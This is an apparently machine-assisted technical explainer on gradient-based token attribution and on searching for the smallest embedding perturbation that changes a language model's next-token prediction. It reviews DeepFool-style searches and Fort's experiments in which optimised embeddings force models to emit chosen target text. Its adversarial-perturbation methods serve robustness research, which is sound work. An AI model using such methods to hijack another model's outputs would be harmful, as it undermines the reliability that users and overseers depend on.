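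The harder problem is deciding which edits are harmless. *perturber* uses a language model as a judge. In a trial on just six texts, the judge accepted every formatting change but only 74% of word-level edits. It also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite, in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two judges assessed the same edits, and their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge was much stricter than the other. An unwanted-flip rate can therefore depend heavily on which judge labelled the edits.

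It is safer to use prompts whose answers a program can calculate, as in the example with three numbers. For other prompts, people can label the edits, and those they disagree about should go into a separate group. Swaps of easily confused words would probably belong in that group. *perturber* treats these swaps as harmless, and they left every model's accuracy on a set of science questions almost unchanged, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed. Some of those changes may be reasonable responses to a sentence whose meaning has shifted slightly.

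## Gradients and the input–output Jacobian

Testing edits directly requires a separate run of the model for each one. Derivatives describe how the final hidden state responds to a very small change in a token's embedding, and a single extra pass through the model gives a score for every token in the prompt. But derivatives are accurate only for changes small enough that the model behaves almost linearly, and deleting or replacing a token is usually a much larger change.

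### One backward pass for every token

Let xₜ be the embedding of the token at position t in the prompt, and let h be the final hidden state. If both have d entries, the derivatives of every entry of h with respect to every entry of xₜ form a d × d matrix:

Jₜ = ∂h / ∂xₜ

Let Jₜ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the embedding of token t. A small perturbation δ of that embedding changes the hidden state by approximately Jₜδ. The matrices Jₜ for all positions, placed side by side, form the input–output Jacobian.

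In Llama-3.2-3B, d is 3,072, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Computing these matrices takes 3,072 backward passes, one for each entry of h. A backward pass, which training also uses to compute gradients, applies the chain rule layer by layer from a single number at the output back to the input. It gives the derivative of that number with respect to every embedding at once.

Most questions about a prediction concern a single number, such as one token's logit. Any number of the form v · h, where v is a fixed vector, has the derivative vᵀJₜ with respect to the embedding at position t. This is a vector–Jacobian product, and one backward pass computes it for all positions without forming the matrices Jₜ. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues) reports one example in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

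The length of the vector–Jacobian product, ‖vᵀJₜ‖, serves as the token's score. It equals the largest first-order change in v · h that a perturbation of length 1 can cause, and the proof takes two lines:

vᵀ(Jₜδ) = (vᵀJₜ)δ ≤ ‖vᵀJₜ‖ ‖δ‖

with equality when δ points in the direction of Jₜᵀv.

The inequality holds because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). "First-order" means the calculation treats the model as linear. The score describes a worst case over all directions. HotFlip takes the dot product of the same kind of gradient with the step to a real token, so its estimate never exceeds the score times the length of that step.

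### Jacobian Scopes

The choice of v determines what the score measures. Liu and colleagues propose three choices.

Semantic Scope sets v to the output embedding of a target token, so v · h is that token's logit. The resulting score measures how sensitive the logit is to each input token. In a description of a person, "Columbia" had the most influence on Llama-3.2-1B's logit for "liberal", and "the South" on its logit for "conservative". The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the logit.

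Fisher Scope measures the effect on the whole distribution. It starts from the Fisher information matrix,

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W contains the output embeddings as rows and diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. The middle factor contains the derivatives of the softmax. F is also the covariance matrix of the output embeddings when we draw tokens according to the model's probabilities. When the hidden state moves by a small step δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ. A step of a given length therefore causes the most divergence along the leading eigenvector of F, which is the v that Fisher Scope uses.

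For the "Paris" example, F has diagonal entries of 0.94 and 0.89, and both off-diagonal entries are −0.77. Its leading eigenvector is (0.72, −0.69), which is almost exactly the direction from "France" to "Paris". For the step (−0.2, 0.2), which makes these two tokens tie, the formula gives a divergence of 0.067 nats, while the true value is 0.073.

Temperature Scope uses the hidden state itself, scaled to length 1. The score then shows which tokens can change the length of h the most. Making h longer without turning it multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the distribution more peaked, as lowering the sampling temperature does. Liu and colleagues designed this version for series of numbers, where the model's probabilities often form a bell curve. If the logits follow a parabola around the most likely number, the variance is

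σ² = 1 / (2b‖h‖)

where b describes how steeply the parabola falls when h has length 1. Doubling the length of h halves the variance.

To compare the three scores, suppose that embeddings also have two entries, and that the Jacobian's rows for the logits of "Paris" and "France" are (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1) at "Eiffel", and (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.1) at "in". These numbers are invented and leave out the rescaling before the output layer. Increasing the first entry of the embedding of "Eiffel" raises the logit for "Paris" and lowers the one for "France", while the same change to "in" raises both. The scores are comparable only within a row.

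| Method | v | Score of "Eiffel" | Score of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope, target "Paris" | (2, 0) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Fisher Scope | (0.72, −0.69) | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Temperature Scope | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.17 | 0.55 |

"In" influences the logit for "Paris" more than "Eiffel" does, but "Eiffel" influences the probabilities far more, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits.

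Fisher Scope ignores every direction except the most sensitive one. Liu and colleagues show that a random perturbation of length ε at position t causes an average divergence of approximately

(ε² / 2d) · Σᵢ λᵢ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖²

where uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of F. In the example, the full sum is 5.5 times as large for "Eiffel" as for "in". The leading term alone is about 37 times as large, since it makes up 99% of the sum for "Eiffel" but only 15% for "in". In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading eigenvalue averaged 37% of the sum of all eigenvalues over 1,000 passages, and the top ten reached 65%. Using up to 256 directions hardly improved the results when Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens. One direction may therefore be enough to find the most influential tokens, but it can badly underestimate the others.

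Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope when several next tokens would be acceptable, as in translation. When Llama-3.2-3B translated "mondo" from Dante's *Inferno* as "world", most of the influence came from that word. For a phrase without a word-for-word equivalent, the influence came from several words.

Temperature Scope has a weaker foundation. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the study all use RMSNorm, which rescales every hidden state to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The length of h can therefore vary only because these constants differ. If they were all equal, every token would score zero. A perturbation can also make the distribution more peaked by turning h, which changes b, so the score captures only part of what determines the model's confidence.

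It still produces recognisable patterns. When Llama continued a series from the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere, the most influential numbers came from earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. In a random walk, where the past contains no such patterns, recent numbers generally had more influence. However, a sudden drop early in the series was also influential, and it happened to resemble a drop just before the end.

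### Gradient times input and contrastive gradients

Several older methods use the same gradient, gₜ = Jₜᵀv, with the target token's output embedding as v. The gradient norm method, also called Semantic Scope, takes the Euclidean length of gₜ. Some versions sum the absolute values of its entries instead. That sum is the largest first-order change when each entry of the input embedding can move by up to 1, so the two versions assume different limits on the perturbation.

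Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, gₜ · xₜ. The result has the units of a logit and can be negative, so it is an attribution score rather than a sensitivity. In a linear model without a constant term, it gives each token's contribution exactly.

"Gradient × input" refers to two different formulas. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result. For a gradient of (2, −1) and an embedding of (1, 2), the dot product is 0, while the entry-by-entry product is (2, −2), which has a length of about 2.83.

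Yin and Neubig also point out that the gradient of a single logit mixes many kinds of evidence. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and ordinary gradient methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking". A contrastive gradient compares the target with a chosen alternative by using the difference between their output embeddings:

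v = w_target − w_alternative

With "crying" as the alternative, the most important word is "dog". With "walking", it is "stop".

If the target is the top token and the alternative is the runner-up, v · h is the logit margin, which makes this version the most useful for studying flips. In the "Paris" example, the contrastive score against "France" is 1.20 for "Eiffel" and 0.20 for "in". Dividing the margin of 0.8 by each score gives a rough estimate of how far that word's embedding would have to move for "France" to tie with the top token. The estimate is 0.67 for "Eiffel" and 4.0 for "in". A lower-ranked token may need a smaller change than the runner-up to overtake the top token, so it helps to repeat the calculation for several alternatives, which takes one backward pass each.

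The gradients have to be subtracted before the length is computed. For "Eiffel", the gradient is (0.6, 0.2) for "Paris" and (−0.6, 0.2) for "France". Both have a length of 0.63, so subtracting the lengths would give zero, even though "Eiffel" has the larger effect on the margin. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) both subtract first.

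### Saturation and integrated gradients

Saturation, where the gradient is zero at an input that fully determines the output, occurs in the example in which either of two clues is enough to predict "Paris". Let a and b be the strengths of the clues, each 1 when the clue is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

With both clues present, a + b is 2. Weakening either clue slightly leaves the sum above 1, so the output stays the same and both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives zero for each clue, because removing one still leaves a sum of 1. If the prediction needs both clues, as in f(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1), both gradients are 1.

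Integrated gradients avoid this kind of saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The path usually starts from a baseline of all-zero embeddings, x′, and runs in a straight line to the actual embeddings, x:

IG = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and α is the fraction of the path covered. Both clues' strengths equal α along the path, so their sum reaches 1 halfway. When either clue is enough, the gradient for each clue is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. When both clues are needed, it is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Each clue therefore gets ½ in both cases. These values equal the Shapley values and have the same limitation as a measure of fragility.

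Saturation can also come from the choice of score. The derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to h is w_target − μ, where μ is again the average output embedding. With only two tokens, this equals the contrastive v multiplied by the rival's probability. If the top token has probability 99% there, the gradient of its log-probability is only 1% of the gradient of the margin, although the network may be just as sensitive to its input. Using logits or the margin avoids this.

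Another problem with integrated gradients in language models is that all the embeddings are close to zero near the start of the path, and the input is unlike anything from training. Liu and colleagues found that at α ≈ 0.01 the gradient was concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, where attention heads direct much of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. The gradients were also very large there, so this part of the path dominated the average and hid the influence of "Columbia". Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

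Normalisation probably contributes to the size of these gradients. The first layer rescales each embedding to a standard length, so a perturbation's effect depends on its size relative to the embedding. When an embedding is at 1% of its normal size, the same perturbation is 100 times as large relative to it. Integrated gradients took about 100 times as much computation as Semantic Scope, because Liu and colleagues approximated the integral with 100 steps.

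Attention sinks also affect gradients at the real input, and early tokens had elevated scores with Temperature Scope. Such a score may still measure sensitivity accurately, since changing the first token's embedding may disturb the prediction if many later positions attend to that token. But the score is poor evidence that the token's meaning mattered.

### Large changes and second derivatives

A gradient becomes less reliable as the change in the input grows. Take f(x) = 3x − x² at x = 1, where the slope is 1. Based on the slope, reducing x to 0.9 should lower the output by 0.1, but it falls by 0.11. Reducing x to 0 should lower the output by 1, but it falls by 2. A step ten times as long makes the error 100 times as large.

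Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, derive the general version of this result. If Δ is the change in all the embeddings, the error of the gradient's prediction is

½|ΔᵀHΔ|

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between the two inputs. Setting a token's embedding to zero moves it by its entire length, so a gradient can predict the effect of a deletion badly even when it is exact for tiny changes. It is easy to check this for a particular token by moving its embedding 1%, 10% and 100% of the way to the replacement and comparing each effect with the gradient's prediction.

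HETA tries to improve on gradients by combining second derivatives with deletion. Its score for token i is

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γKᵢ)

- Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the final position. It follows attention through the layers, weights it by the size of the vectors the heads copy, and adds up to 1 over all tokens.
- Sᵢ measures how strongly the target's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes.
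- Kᵢ is the KL divergence caused by masking the token.

Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. These coefficients weight terms with different units, so the balance between the terms depends on the scale of the embeddings.

The full Hessian for 20 tokens with embeddings of 768 numbers has about 236 million entries. HETA therefore estimates Sᵢ from the Hessian's products with random vectors of +1s and −1s, which can be computed without forming the matrix. This still takes a lot of computation. For Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives only in the last six layers. HETA also masks each token, which adds another run per token, so it loses the main advantage of gradients.

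Second derivatives help at a peak but not on a plateau. For f(x) = 1 − x², the slope at x = 0 is zero, but the second derivative is −2, which shows that any step will lower the output. Pramanik and colleagues motivate HETA with f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and integrated gradients can be zero, but the second derivatives are zero there too.

The same problem occurs when either of two clues is enough for the prediction. The second derivatives are zero, and masking one clue changes nothing, so HETA gives both clues a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives them ½ each.

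HETA's estimate of Sᵢ also leaves out interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues present them as a reason to use the Hessian. The random vectors cover only the token's own embedding, and the estimate keeps only that token's part of the product. For example, if f(a, b) = a · b, where the output requires both clues, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, so Sᵢ is zero for each clue. An appendix defines Sᵢ to include these interactions, but the formula in the main text omits them.

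### The detached Jacobian

The ordinary Jacobian describes small changes, but multiplying it by the embeddings doesn't reproduce the hidden state. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a different matrix that does. A transformer's nonlinear operations can take the form A(x) · x, in which a multiplier that depends on the input acts on the input itself. Golden runs the model once, freezes every such multiplier at its value in that run, and then takes the derivative. The frozen quantities are the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions. The result is the detached Jacobian, J⁺ₜ, and

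h = Σₜ J⁺ₜxₜ

For models including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 14B, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, so the equation is exact for practical purposes.

The activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) shows how the two kinds of derivative differ. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so Swish(2) = 1.76. The detached derivative is 0.881, while the ordinary derivative is 1.091 because it includes the change in the sigmoid.

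| | Detached derivative | Ordinary derivative | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 2 (derivative times 2) | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Change from x = 2 to x = 2.1 (derivative times 0.1) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The detached Jacobian reproduces a run's output exactly but gives the wrong response to a small change in the input, so it is unsuitable for measuring sensitivity. The ordinary Jacobian gives the right response, although it doesn't reproduce the output. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and argues that this matters less for language models because most nearby points don't correspond to any token. That is a fair defence when the aim is to explain one run, but a study of robustness has to compare different inputs.

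The detached Jacobian is more useful for attribution. The product of a token's output embedding with J⁺ₜxₜ is gradient times input in the frozen model, and these products add up to the token's logit. Oh and Schuler's decomposition is similar but leaves a remainder. Golden's method leaves none because Golden freezes part of each activation function instead of using its tangent line, and applies the method to models whose linear layers have no constant terms. Like Oh and Schuler's decomposition, it keeps the attention weights fixed, so it can't reliably predict the effect of a deletion.

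Golden also examined how many directions in each matrix matter. One measure is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if the matrix responds to only one direction of the input. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, and was higher for later tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Computing the full matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on this model, far longer than a single vector–Jacobian product.

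### Influence shared across models

Jacobians can also show which tokens matter throughout a document, rather than for one prediction. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, define a token's marginal influence as its share of the model's total sensitivity. Let J(s, t) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits at position t with respect to the embedding at position s. The influence of token s is

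jₛ = Σₜ ‖J(s, t)‖ / Σᵣ Σₜ ‖J(r, t)‖

where the norms are Frobenius norms and r runs over all input positions. If the sums in the numerator are 6, 3 and 1 for three tokens, their influences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Maiorca and colleagues compared this quantity with the attention each token receives, averaged over heads and positions and weighted by the size of the vectors that the heads copy. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.635 over 85 documents, after removing the effect of a token's position. The correlation was almost zero when the two measurements came from different documents.

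Tokens that receive more attention would be expected to have more influence because, if the attention weights stay fixed, a head's contribution to the Jacobian is its attention weight multiplied by a constant matrix. This explanation leaves out changes in attention, and a correlation of 0.635 still allows for tokens that receive much attention but have little influence. The pattern also doesn't require attention, since influence in Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention mechanism, matched the average attention pattern of other models about as well as a transformer's influence did.

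Marginal influence is also similar across models. For 16 models from six families, each model's influence scores correlated on average at 0.772 with the consensus of the others. To save computation, Maiorca and colleagues approximated influence in this comparison by the gradient of the log-probability of the token that actually came next.

They also prove that two models with similar predictions must have similar influences, under certain conditions. A version with one input and one output shows the main idea. Suppose that two models' outputs differ by at most ε at every point within a distance r. The difference between them can then change by at most 2ε over that distance, so their average slopes differ by at most 2ε/r. If neither model's slope changes by more than M per unit of distance, their slopes at the starting point can differ by at most

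2ε/r + Mr

With ε = 0.01, M = 0.1 and r = 0.45, the limit is about 0.09. Without a limit on curvature, one output could oscillate rapidly around the other, so the slopes could differ greatly even though the outputs were almost equal. For language models, the proof also assumes that each prediction depends on the token just before it, and that the influence of earlier tokens fades with distance.

Maiorca and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that shared a tokeniser and found that pairs with more similar logits tended to have more similar influences. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem requires the logits to stay similar when embeddings change slightly, and they compared the logits on unchanged text.

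Two models can have identical influence scores and still differ greatly in robustness. If every derivative in one model were ten times as large as in the other, the scores would still match, because each derivative is divided by the total. A small model could therefore help choose which tokens to perturb in a larger one, but the size of the effect has to be measured in the larger model.

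## Searching for the smallest embedding change that alters the prediction

The gradient of the logit margin shows how fast the top token's lead shrinks when an embedding moves. Dividing the lead by that rate gives a first estimate of how far the embedding must move before another token becomes the top prediction. A search can then test the estimate on the model and correct it.

### The margin and its first-order estimate

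Let x be the embeddings of the prompt, joined into one long vector, and let m(x) be the logit margin of the original top token. The adversarial margin in embedding space is the length of the shortest perturbation that removes this lead:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that m(x + δ) ≤ 0

An exact tie counts as a flip, as it does in *Robustness of classifiers*.

For a small perturbation, the margin changes by about g · δ, where g is its gradient. A step of length s directly against g lowers the margin by s‖g‖, which uses up the whole lead when

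r* ≈ m / ‖g‖

Suppose only one token's embedding can change, the margin is 2, and the margin's gradient with respect to that embedding has length 4. The smallest change that alters the prediction then has an estimated length of 2 / 4 = 0.5. This is only a rough estimate, unlike the result of the similar formula for the output layer, because the layers between the embedding and the output are not linear.

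As at the output layer, the estimate should be the smallest ratio over all rivals. In the "Paris" example, moving the embedding of "Eiffel" gave a ratio of 0.67 for "France". For "Rome", the gap is 3.6 and its gradient has length 0.72, so the ratio is 5.0, which makes "France" the nearer rival.

### Why surviving random noise proves little

The √d gap between random and worst-case perturbations applies here too. The slope along a random direction is typically about 4 / √4,096 = 0.0625, and in half of all directions the margin rises. In a typical direction that lowers the margin, a step of about 2 / 0.0625 = 32 is needed to flip the prediction, compared with 0.5 in the worst direction.

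Suppose an experimenter adds random noise of length 8, sixteen times the worst-case distance. In the linear approximation, the resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of 4 × 8 / 64 = 0.5. The prediction flips only if the margin falls by 2, or four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000. A thousand trials would most likely produce no flips, and the prediction would look very stable even though a worst-case perturbation of length 0.5 can change it. Even at length 32, only about 16% of random perturbations cause a flip.

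Claims of robustness often rest on tests that change embeddings at random. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) evaluates a training method by adding independent Gaussian noise to each embedding, and separately by moving all the embeddings along one shared random direction. In both tests, the loss of the model trained this way rose less than the baseline's. This is useful evidence about random corruption, but the smallest change that alters the prediction may be no larger than before, because both tests use random directions.

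Searching even a small random subspace can find a much smaller prediction-changing perturbation than adding random noise does. For linear classifiers, *Robustness of classifiers* proves that the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction within a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(d/k) times as long as the smallest in the full d-dimensional space. If the embedding has 4,096 dimensions and the true minimum is 0.5, searching a random 41-dimensional subspace would find a change of length about 5, compared with about 32 along a single random direction.

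The same result holds for curved decision boundaries only if they are flat enough. With a true margin of 0.5 and a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem guarantees the result with 80% probability only if the boundary curves no more sharply than a sphere with a radius of about 11 million. Nobody has shown that language models meet this condition, so the factor of 64 is a rough estimate of the gap and can't reliably convert one distance into the other.

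### Step, recompute, shrink

*DeepFool* (2015) introduced an iterative search for image classifiers that repeats the linear estimate until the decision changes. Adapted to next-token prediction, it works as follows:

1. For each rival, compute its logit gap to the top token and the gradient of that gap.
2. Choose the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient length.
3. Move the embeddings by that distance in the direction that closes the gap fastest.
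4. Recompute everything at the new position, and repeat until the top token changes.
5. Shrink the total perturbation and keep the shortest version that still causes a flip.

The last step is an addition to the basic method. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes the move in step 3 as

x_new = x + (|gap| / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the gradient of the rival's logit minus the top token's. The length of this move is the gap divided by ‖w‖, the same ratio as in step 2.

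For the prediction with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the true margin at distance s along the search direction might be 2 − 4s + s². The first step, of length 0.5, leaves a margin of 0.25. The slope there is −3, so the second step has length 0.083 and leaves a margin of 0.007. A third, smaller step reaches the tie at s = 0.586. If the margin is instead 2 − 4s − s², the first step overshoots and flips the prediction, with a margin of −0.25. Shrinking the perturbation then finds the tie at s = 0.449.

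Step 1 is slow for a language model because the vocabulary is large and each rival token needs its own backward pass. An experimenter would normally check only the ten or twenty highest-scoring rivals, and so might miss a low-ranked token with a steep gradient. Requiring a slightly negative margin before counting a flip also helps rule out numerical noise.

A successful search gives only an upper bound on the adversarial margin. If it finds a flip at 0.586, the true margin may be smaller, because a nearer flip may lie in a direction that the search never tried. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Restarting from several random points and keeping the shortest result can improve the bound, but no number of restarts guarantees finding the smallest change. A search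 that finds no flip may have stalled where the gradient is close to zero.

We can bound the distance to the nearest flip from both sides if we know how sharply the model's margin can curve. Suppose the margin's second derivative is between −2 and 2 in every direction throughout the region. The linear prediction at distance s is then wrong by at most s². A flip must exist within distance s if 4s ≥ 2 + s², which first holds at about s = 0.586. No flip can exist within distance s if 4s < 2 − s², which holds up to about s = 0.449. The two curves in the example are the extreme cases.

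*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a condition of this form for a linear classifier that takes a text's embedding as input. The difficulty is finding a limit on curvature that holds for a whole transformer, which requires methods that prove lower bounds.

### Which changes count as small

An adversarial margin of 0.5 means little unless the experimenter states how the length of the embedding change is measured, which tokens' embeddings can change, and how long those embeddings are.

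Euclidean length limits the total perturbation. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, instead limits the change in each entry. The worst perturbation under this norm moves every entry by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative, and the first-order estimate becomes

r*∞ ≈ m / Σ|gᵢ|

If a gradient of length 4 spreads evenly over 4,096 entries, each derivative has size 0.0625 and their absolute values add up to 256. The maximum-norm estimate is then 2 / 256, or about 0.008 per entry. Moving every entry by that much gives a Euclidean length of 0.5, so both norms describe the same perturbation. But if the whole gradient lies in one entry, the maximum-norm estimate rises to 0.5 and the Euclidean estimate stays the same. A ranking of prompts by fragility can therefore depend on the norm. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, notes that DeepFool's search extends to other norms.

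Testing with random noise also makes the prediction look more robust than it is under the maximum norm. If each entry moves by a random amount between −ε and ε in the evenly spread example, ε has to be about 0.87 before a typical shift in the margin reaches 2, which is 111 times the worst-case value. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves that this ratio grows with √d for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

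The result also depends on **which tokens can move**. When several embeddings move together, the squares of their gradient lengths add. If "Eiffel" and "in" can both move, the combined gradient has length √(1.20² + 0.20²) = 1.22, and the estimate falls only from 0.67 to 0.66 because the gradient for "Eiffel" is much longer. With twenty tokens whose gradients each have length 4, the estimate falls from 0.5 when one can move to 0.11 when all can, and each embedding moves by only 0.025. Allowing more tokens to move can never increase the true margin, so a long prompt tends to look more fragile than a short one if everything in it can move. Moving one token at a time is better for finding the vulnerable words, and moving all of them together is better for assessing the prediction as a whole.

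Embeddings differ in length, so *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) scales the noise it adds to each token's vector, position vector included, by that vector's root mean square. At a noise level of 0.1, the noise is about 10% as long as the vector.

Dividing each distance by the length of the token's embedding can reverse a ranking in an adversarial search. Suppose the margin is 2, one token has an embedding of length 1 and a gradient of length 4, and another has an embedding of length 10 and a gradient of length 1. The first embedding has to move 0.5 to change the prediction and the second has to move 2, so the first token looks more fragile. But those distances are 50% and 20% of the embeddings' lengths, so the second token looks more fragile in relative terms. The relative figure is usually easier to compare across models, because their embeddings can have very different scales.

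Some methods instead give every token a perturbation of the same size. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) does this by using only the sign of each gradient component. It aims to find the tokens in a generated answer that lose the most support, so a fixed step suits it better than a search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

### How much text one embedding can control

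A large enough change to an embedding can determine a long stretch of text, not only the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, first posted in December 2023, Fort (2025) measured how long this stretch can be.

Fort gave each model a prompt of random tokens and chose a random target text. An optimiser then adjusted the embeddings of the first a tokens to make the target as probable as possible. The score for each run was the fraction of target tokens that the model ranked first. Fort increased the length of the target and recorded the length at which success fell to 50%, t_max. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of embeddings under control:

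t_max = κa

For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available research model, t_max was 124 tokens with one embedding, 262 with two, 510 with four and 910 with eight. The constant κ is therefore the number of output tokens that one embedding can control. The relation also held when Fort changed only a fraction f of the entries, or required one perturbation to produce n different targets after n different prompts. In general,

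t_max = κfa / n

The table gives κ for all eight models. The last column compares the information in the embedding with the information in the text it controls.

| Model | Entries per embedding | Output tokens per embedding (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
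| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

An embedding in Pythia-1.4B contains 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so the embedding could in principle specify about 2,100 tokens. In practice it controlled 128 tokens, or about one bit of output for every 16 bits of input.

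Fort describes this ratio as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25, and concludes that κ is proportional to the length of the embedding. The table shows a looser relationship. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have embeddings of the same length, but κ is three times as high for Pythia-1.4B. It is also lower for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-1.4B, although the larger model has longer embeddings.

The position of the altered embedding mattered surprisingly little. For Pythia-70M, κ stayed near 24 with up to about 100 random tokens between the altered embedding and the target. It declined slowly beyond that, and was still about 8 with 2,000 tokens in between.

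These experiments show how much an embedding can control. They don't measure an adversarial margin, the smallest change that flips the prediction, because Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 entries in the first token's embedding made a model answer "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The listed changes have a combined Euclidean length of about 18, and the experiment doesn't show whether a length of 1 would have been enough.

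Later studies of compression found a similar capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained one extra input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given text. The longest text of random words that could be reproduced was 65 tokens for Pythia-160M, 72 for Pythia-410M and 139 for Pythia-1.4B. Fort's figures for the same models are 36, 70 and 128.

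The results agree more closely than one might expect, since Kuratov and colleagues required more than 99% of the tokens to be right, Fort required only half, and their training procedures differed. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 316 tokens with embeddings of the same length as Pythia-1.4B's, further evidence that dimension alone doesn't determine capacity. With ordinary text from books, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from one vector.

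Kuratov and colleagues, like Fort, gave the model the correct preceding tokens when they checked each prediction, which hides the effect of an early mistake on later predictions. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1-8B generate the 1,568 tokens by itself and found that accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40% on average. When they required a perfect reproduction, one vector still determined about 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the reported capacity is real.

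*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) also required exact reproduction, and tested models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly as the number of trained vectors increased from one to five (R² = 0.999 for book text and 0.995 for random tokens). Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues note the similarity to Fort's results but didn't study the connection in detail.

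Meyer and colleagues explain the linear trend by counting. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a model can distinguish only some finite number N of values for one input vector, and Nᵃ combinations for a vectors. There are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V. Every text can have its own input only if Vⁿ ≤ Nᵃ, or

n ≤ a · log N / log V

This upper limit is proportional to the number of vectors. Its simplest form was 8 to 20 times the measured slope, depending on the model. The counting argument explains why control has a limit, but it does not give the distance to the nearest flip.

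In the compression experiments, Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors, reached from the same starting point with different optimiser settings, were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. If the perturbations that flip the prediction are similarly spread out, a search may find one that is much longer than the shortest.

### When real inputs are tokens

A user of a text-only model can change an embedding only by replacing the token with another, whose embedding is often much more than 0.5 away. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distances between the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT. In the maximum norm, the closest two are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations in that study are 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the distance between the closest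 pair.

A perturbation can affect the model without corresponding to any edit of the text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) matched each adversarially perturbed embedding to the most similar token in the vocabulary and, on every task, recovered the original text exactly.

If the true margin for one token is 3, replacing that token with any other whose embedding is less than 3 away can't change the prediction. But a search can't guarantee this, because it gives only an upper bound on the margin.

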